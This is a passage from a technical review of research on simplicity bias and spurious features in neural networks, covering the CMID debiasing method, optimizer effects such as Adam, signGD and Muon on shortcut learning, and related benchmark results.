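CMID trains without group labels, but Vasudeva and colleagues used them to select models. For the four worst-group tests, they tried several learning rates and penalty schedules and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. So someone still had to identify the spurious feature and label examples for it, though far fewer than group DRO requires. They followed Liu and colleagues in selecting models this way, so the comparison with JTT is reasonably fair. But the results don't show how well either method would work if nobody knew the spurious feature.

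The other tests also used some information about the shift. For Adult-Confounded, the researchers took between 5 and 50 training examples from each race-and-sex subgroup and repeated examples until every subgroup had 50. They chose the model with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on this balanced set. They used the same rule on Colored MNIST, but do not state how often color agrees with the label in the validation images. For Camelyon17, they chose the model with the best accuracy at the fourth hospital. This procedure is the most realistic of these because it requires data from one more hospital but no knowledge of what differs between hospitals.

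*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) found model selection crucial for methods of this kind, especially with many groups and classes. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) tested a different debiasing method with and without group labels in the validation set. Without the labels, it selected models by worst-class accuracy, and results dropped significantly on CelebA and less on Waterbirds. Most blond people in CelebA's validation set are women, so a model can do well on the blond class while failing on blond men. Vasudeva and colleagues report no such comparison for CMID.

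Published tables differ on whether JTT uses bias labels for validation. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists it as using no bias labels for training or validation, while *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* marks it as using them for validation. The second description is correct for the JTT results above.

### Results that limit the claim

CMID did less well in two other experiments. One used a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, in which each digit has its own color in 95% of training images and colors are random in the test set. CMID scored 87.12%, better than LfF's 80.57% but far below ReBias's 96.96%. Vasudeva and colleagues attribute this to ReBias's focus on color and texture, and later evidence supports this explanation. In *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes* (2024), ReBias did slightly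 worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds at all four levels of bias tested. So a method designed for a known type of bias can do much better than CMID on that type, but the advantage may not carry over to other types.

The other experiment replaced the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. CMID raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.8 points, from 67.3% to 70.1%, compared with 11.7 points for the ResNet. Poor tuning may partly explain the smaller gain, since the transformer's average accuracy under ERM was just 83.8%. Even so, this is the only test of CMID on an image transformer, and it gives little reason to expect the ResNet result to carry over to other image transformers.

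Large-scale pretraining does not remove the underlying problem. Vasudeva and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, by having it match each Waterbirds image to "a landbird" or "a waterbird". Its worst-group accuracy was 29.3%. CLIP had no training on the task, so the comparison with CMID is uneven, but the result does show that the pretrained model had a strong bias of its own. Trying to correct such a model after pretraining can lower its worst-group accuracy further. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) used UrbanCars, a dataset in which backgrounds and nearby objects are spurious. A linear classifier on a pretrained model's features reached 38.71% on the worst group. Three published debiasing methods, applied to those features, lowered this to between 3.23% and 11.29%.

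### The same benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

No later paper appears to have run CMID as a baseline, so all its results come from its developers. For example, the memorization-guided paper compares its method with eleven others on Waterbirds, including JTT, EIIL and LfF, but not CMID.

This makes small differences between CMID and its rivals hard to interpret, because even familiar baselines' scores vary from paper to paper. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment and 72.6% in the results that Vasudeva and colleagues took from Liu and colleagues. It was 81.2%, only 3 points below CMID, in the memorization-guided paper, which gave the two classes equal weight and used no group labels even for validation. Group DRO's score on the same dataset is 91.4% in some papers and 86.5% in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*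 (2026). The 2.4-point difference between JTT and CMID is smaller than the variation in either baseline's score.

Researchers still use Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, but newer methods now outperform CMID on the image datasets. The memorization-guided method reaches 91.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds without group labels for training or validation. Like CMID, it starts with a model meant to capture the spurious feature, but it uses that model to choose which 10% of the training data to keep. CPT, a 2024 method that uses group labels, reaches 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA, according to the dual-branch paper.

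CMID's result on CivilComments compares better with later work. Its worst-group accuracy is 74.8% with BERT, higher than the best accuracies in *UNMASK*, which are 71.8% with BERT and 72.1% with RoBERTa, a related language model.

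## How the optimizer changes the bias, and when the bias helps

CMID adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In 2025, Vasudeva and Sharan, with other co-authors, kept the loss the same and changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, and found that Adam is more resistant to simplicity bias.

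### From gradient descent to signGD

Gradient descent moves the weights W against the gradient G of the loss, with step size η:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t$$

A weight whose gradient is ten times larger moves ten times as far. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the same rule but estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (M̂) and one of their squares (V̂), and divides the first by the square root of the second:

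$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat{M}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{V}_t}}$$

The division removes much of the difference in scale between weights. If both averages cover only the current step, the ratio becomes G/|G|, which is +1 or −1. This simplified form of Adam, called signGD, moves every weight the same distance, and the gradient determines only the direction.

### Why taking the sign bends the boundary

The main theorems in *The Rich and the Simple* concern data with two informative coordinates. In one example, one class forms a single Gaussian cluster around (−0.375, 0), and the other forms two clusters, around (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). A vertical line separates the classes fairly well using only the first coordinate. The second coordinate also helps, because a point far above or below the middle probably belongs to the class with two clusters, but no single straight line can capture this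 pattern. The best boundary is bent and lies close to x₁ = −|x₂|/2.

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron has a weight vector w, computes max(0, w·x) and counts toward one of the two classes. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that under gradient descent with very small steps, every weight vector ends up pointing left or right along the first axis, so the boundary is the straight line x₁ = 0. Under signGD, the weight vectors for the two-cluster class end up pointing along (1, 1) or (1, −1), and those for the other class point along (−1, 0). The boundary is then x₁ = −|x₂|/3, which depends on both features.

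A neuron for the two-cluster class that points right and slightly up responds to almost every point in both right-hand clusters. Both clusters pull it to the right, but one also pulls it up and the other down, so the vertical pulls nearly cancel. When the neuron is 10 degrees above the axis, the paper's formula gives a gradient whose horizontal component is about 31 times the vertical one. Gradient descent therefore moves the neuron almost horizontally, which turns it toward the axis, where the vertical pull is weaker still. SignGD ignores the sizes of the two components. As long as there is any upward pull, it moves the neuron equally far up and right, so the neuron approaches 45 degrees. For the neurons of the single-cluster class, the vertical step reverses direction from one iteration to the next, and only the leftward movement accumulates.

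These theorems assume unlimited data and a linear loss. Networks trained on finite samples with an ordinary loss and full Adam produced similar boundaries, but the gain in accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points across the settings reported. Adam's boundary was also less bent when the researchers trained on batches of 50 examples instead of the full dataset.

### Features learned but not used

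The differences were much larger when the simple feature was spurious. In one experiment, handwritten 0s had a red patch in the corner, while 1s and 2s had a green one. On test images with the colors swapped, a two-layer network scored 66.6% when trained with SGD and 86% when trained with Adam.

The researchers also used MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues' stacked images of digits and vehicles, in a version where the digit matched the label 95% of the time and the vehicle always did. They measured worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-18 in three ways:

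| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Original images, after retraining the last layer | 71.04% | 84.66% |

For the last row, they froze the network up to its final layer and fitted a new final layer on data with equal numbers from each group. The frozen layers could not learn anything new, so they must already have contained information about the vehicles. The network trained with SGD had got almost every image in the worst group wrong because its original final layer gave much more weight to the digit than to the vehicle.

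This refines Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore complex features. Shuffling a feature shows whether a network uses it, but not whether the network has learned it. Adam's advantage of about 14 points after retraining suggests that the network trained with Adam also learned the vehicles better. Without retraining, that network still misclassified most of the worst group, and retraining one layer helped far more than changing the optimizer. Unlike switching to Adam, though, that retraining needs group labels.

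Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on strings of 50 binary inputs. A function of eight inputs determined the label, and one other input, the simple but spurious feature, agreed with the label 90% of the time. Networks trained with Adam and with SGD both learned the spurious feature early. Those trained with Adam then largely discarded it as they learned the eight-input function, while those trained with SGD retained it.

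### Adam on the standard benchmarks

The paper's appendix gives results for the four datasets on which CMID's developers measured worst-group accuracy. Each figure is an average over four runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Dataset | SGD: worst group | Adam: worst group | SGD: average | Adam: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94% | 73.44 ± 2.57% | 85.74% | 86.33% |
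| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09% | 68.19 ± 2.66% | 93.73% | 94.10% |
| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59% | 67.21 ± 1.93% | 80.17% | 81.78% |
| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22% | 69.64 ± 2.18% | 72.99% | 83.71% |

Adam's worst-group accuracy is significantly better than SGD's on the two text datasets, but the differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. Vasudeva and colleagues nonetheless describe Adam as significantly better on all of these datasets. They note that SGD is standard for images and Adam for text, so Adam helped clearly only where most people already use it. Its 1.5-point gain on Waterbirds is far below CMID's gain of nearly 12 points over ordinary training.

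The CivilComments result may also overstate the optimizer's effect on simplicity bias. SGD's average accuracy there was almost 11 points lower than Adam's, so SGD may have trained the language model poorly. MultiNLI is better evidence, because the average accuracies are close but the worst-group accuracies differ by almost 13 points.

### Muon and the dominant components

Muon is a newer optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A gradient matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ the gradient's strength along each one. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1, so it moves the weights by approximately UVᵀ. SignGD similarly equalizes the sizes of the updates to individual weights. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) studied spectral gradient descent (SpecGD), an idealized version of Muon without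 momentum.

Their theory uses a linear model and classes of unequal size. Each class corresponds to one principal component of the data, and the largest class to the most dominant one. If class c makes up a share p_c of the data, the noise has variance σ² and the class means have length 1, the weight on its component grows as

$$w_c(t) = w_c^*\left(1 - e^{-(p_c + \sigma^2)t}\right) \ \text{(gradient descent)}, \qquad w_c(t) = \min(t,\, w_c^*) \ \text{(SpecGD)}$$

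where t is training time and w_c* = p_c/(p_c + σ²) is the final value. Take the paper's example of three classes with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and σ² = 0.125. Gradient descent gets 95% of the way to the final value for the largest class at t = 4.8, but needs until t = 9.2 for the smallest. SpecGD learns all three at the same rate, so it finishes the smallest class first, at t = 0.62, and the largest at t = 0.80. The two methods scale their steps differently, so only the order is comparable, not the total times.

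SpecGD and gradient descent end at the same solution, so in this analysis SpecGD's advantage exists only early in training, and benefiting from it requires stopping early. The researchers prove that if the smallest class is rare enough, SpecGD's advantage in loss on that class grows at least linearly until SpecGD has fitted the class. This holds even if gradient descent also normalizes the overall size of its steps.

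To connect this to shortcuts, they examined a version of Colored MNIST in which color matched the label 99% of the time. The dominant components corresponded to color and weaker ones to the digit's shape. Muon improved earlier than two comparison optimizers on images whose color matched the wrong label. It also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on MNIST-CIFAR, MultiNLI and CelebA. But Adam eventually matched Muon on MNIST-CIFAR and CelebA and did better on MultiNLI, so the experiments give little reason to prefer Muon to Adam for avoiding shortcuts.

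*From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) adds that the difference between Muon and gradient descent depends on batch size. The idealized Muon learns features in parallel when each step uses the full dataset, but with small batches it can learn stronger features before weaker ones. Gradient noise thus restores a source of simplicity bias, which fits the earlier observation that small batches made Adam's decision boundary less bent.

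### When the bias is worth keeping

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Sharan and their co-authors note that simplicity bias can help in-distribution generalization. They conclude that either simpler or richer features may be preferable, depending on the problem.

A spurious feature can improve in-distribution accuracy. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove this for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the invariant feature with an unrelated one and checking how closely the model's output still follows the original label. The penalty strength that minimizes test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases this reliance. Tuning the penalty on in-distribution validation data will therefore select a model that uses the spurious feature.

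Removing the bias does not always make networks more robust to shifts, either. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with one added bright pixel whose position gave away the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam, but Muon overtook SGD as they made the pixel brighter. They attribute this to SGD learning the stronger feature first, which protects the network from the shortcut unless the pixel is the stronger feature, in which case the bias leads the network to it. An optimizer that learns both features at once therefore helps only when the pixel is stronger. Changing the optimizer thus depends on much the same assumption as CMID, that the spurious feature is the easiest for networks to learn.

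They also found a case where the bias helps a network generalize to unseen combinations. Their network had seven input formats and seven output formats, with a shared layer between them, and the task was the same for every pairing. They trained it on 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, it also worked on the other 35, because the shared layer learned the common structure. With SpecGD, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest. The network was linear and the task artificial, so the result shows that SpecGD can fail in this way, but not how often it does.

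A weaker simplicity bias helps on other tasks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues varied the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. They trained many networks with a given activation function, adjusted the function to improve validation accuracy, and repeated the process. For image classification, the learned activation functions did little better than the standard ReLU, max(0, z), and some closely resembled a common smooth variant of it. They gave clear gains on regression, on many of 16 tabular datasets, and on arithmetic tasks such as modular addition, where training was about ten times faster. On regression tasks, the more accurate networks also computed more complex functions.

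Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. The optimizer experiments don't contradict this, but they show that the architecture is not the only cause, since they changed the update rule and kept the network the same. Their results on shortcuts also suggest that both matter. An activation function optimized for photographs made networks use the photograph in collages of a digit and a photograph, but with enough training the networks came to rely mainly on the digit.

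Noise in the training inputs can make the bias harmful even without a spurious feature. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits, flipping some bits at random but computing the labels from the original strings. They chose a target function for which a much simpler rule predicted the labels from the noisy strings about as well as the target did. The transformers learned the simpler rule, which failed on clean strings. With an added loss term that penalized functions whose output rarely changes when a bit flips, the transformers could learn the target, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. LSTMs, an older type of network with less simplicity bias, overfitted the noisy data and also failed, so having less of the bias was not enough by itself.

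### Training several different models

If nobody knows in advance whether the simple feature is spurious, another option is to train models that use different features and choose among them later. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained up to 96 classifiers at once. For each pair, they penalized similarity between the classifiers' input gradients, which measure how each output responds to small changes in the input.

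They tested this on collages of four images, each of which predicted the label. All 32 classifiers trained without the penalty used only the handwritten digit, and scored about 50%, no better than guessing, when only one of the other images predicted the label. When 96 classifiers were trained with the penalty, the best one for each of those other images scored 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Classifiers trained on collages where only that image predicted the label scored 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7%.

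The gains on more realistic data were smaller. On photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%. The researchers picked the best classifier by its test accuracy, so these figures assume a perfect choice. In practice, choosing a classifier would require a small set of shifted data or expert knowledge. CMID's developers also used information about the shift to select models, so this is less of a disadvantage than it seems. The advantage over CMID is that training does not discourage the use of simple features. When color is the true feature, as in MCOLOR, the collection could include a classifier that uses it.

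*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to pretrained image models that adapt to unlabeled test images by becoming more confident in their predictions. Five runs of an existing method on blurred photographs ended with nearly the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The proposed method instead adapts several different copies of part of the model and combines their predictions, which improves accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

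### Auditing large models with simple ones

Vasudeva and colleagues, who developed CMID, propose using simple models more broadly to audit and refine much larger ones. No test of this on a large pretrained model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

The experiment with colored patches includes a small version of such an audit. The researchers trained a linear model on the same task and compared its predictions on the color-swapped images with those of the two-layer networks. Its predictions matched the SGD network's on 95.5% of images and the Adam network's on 84%, correctly indicating that the SGD network had learned a simpler rule. But these rates and the networks' accuracies together imply that the linear model classified about 70% of the images correctly, so it was not relying on the patch alone. Agreement with a simple model can therefore show that a large model's rule is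 simple, but an auditor would still have to check whether the rule is a shortcut.
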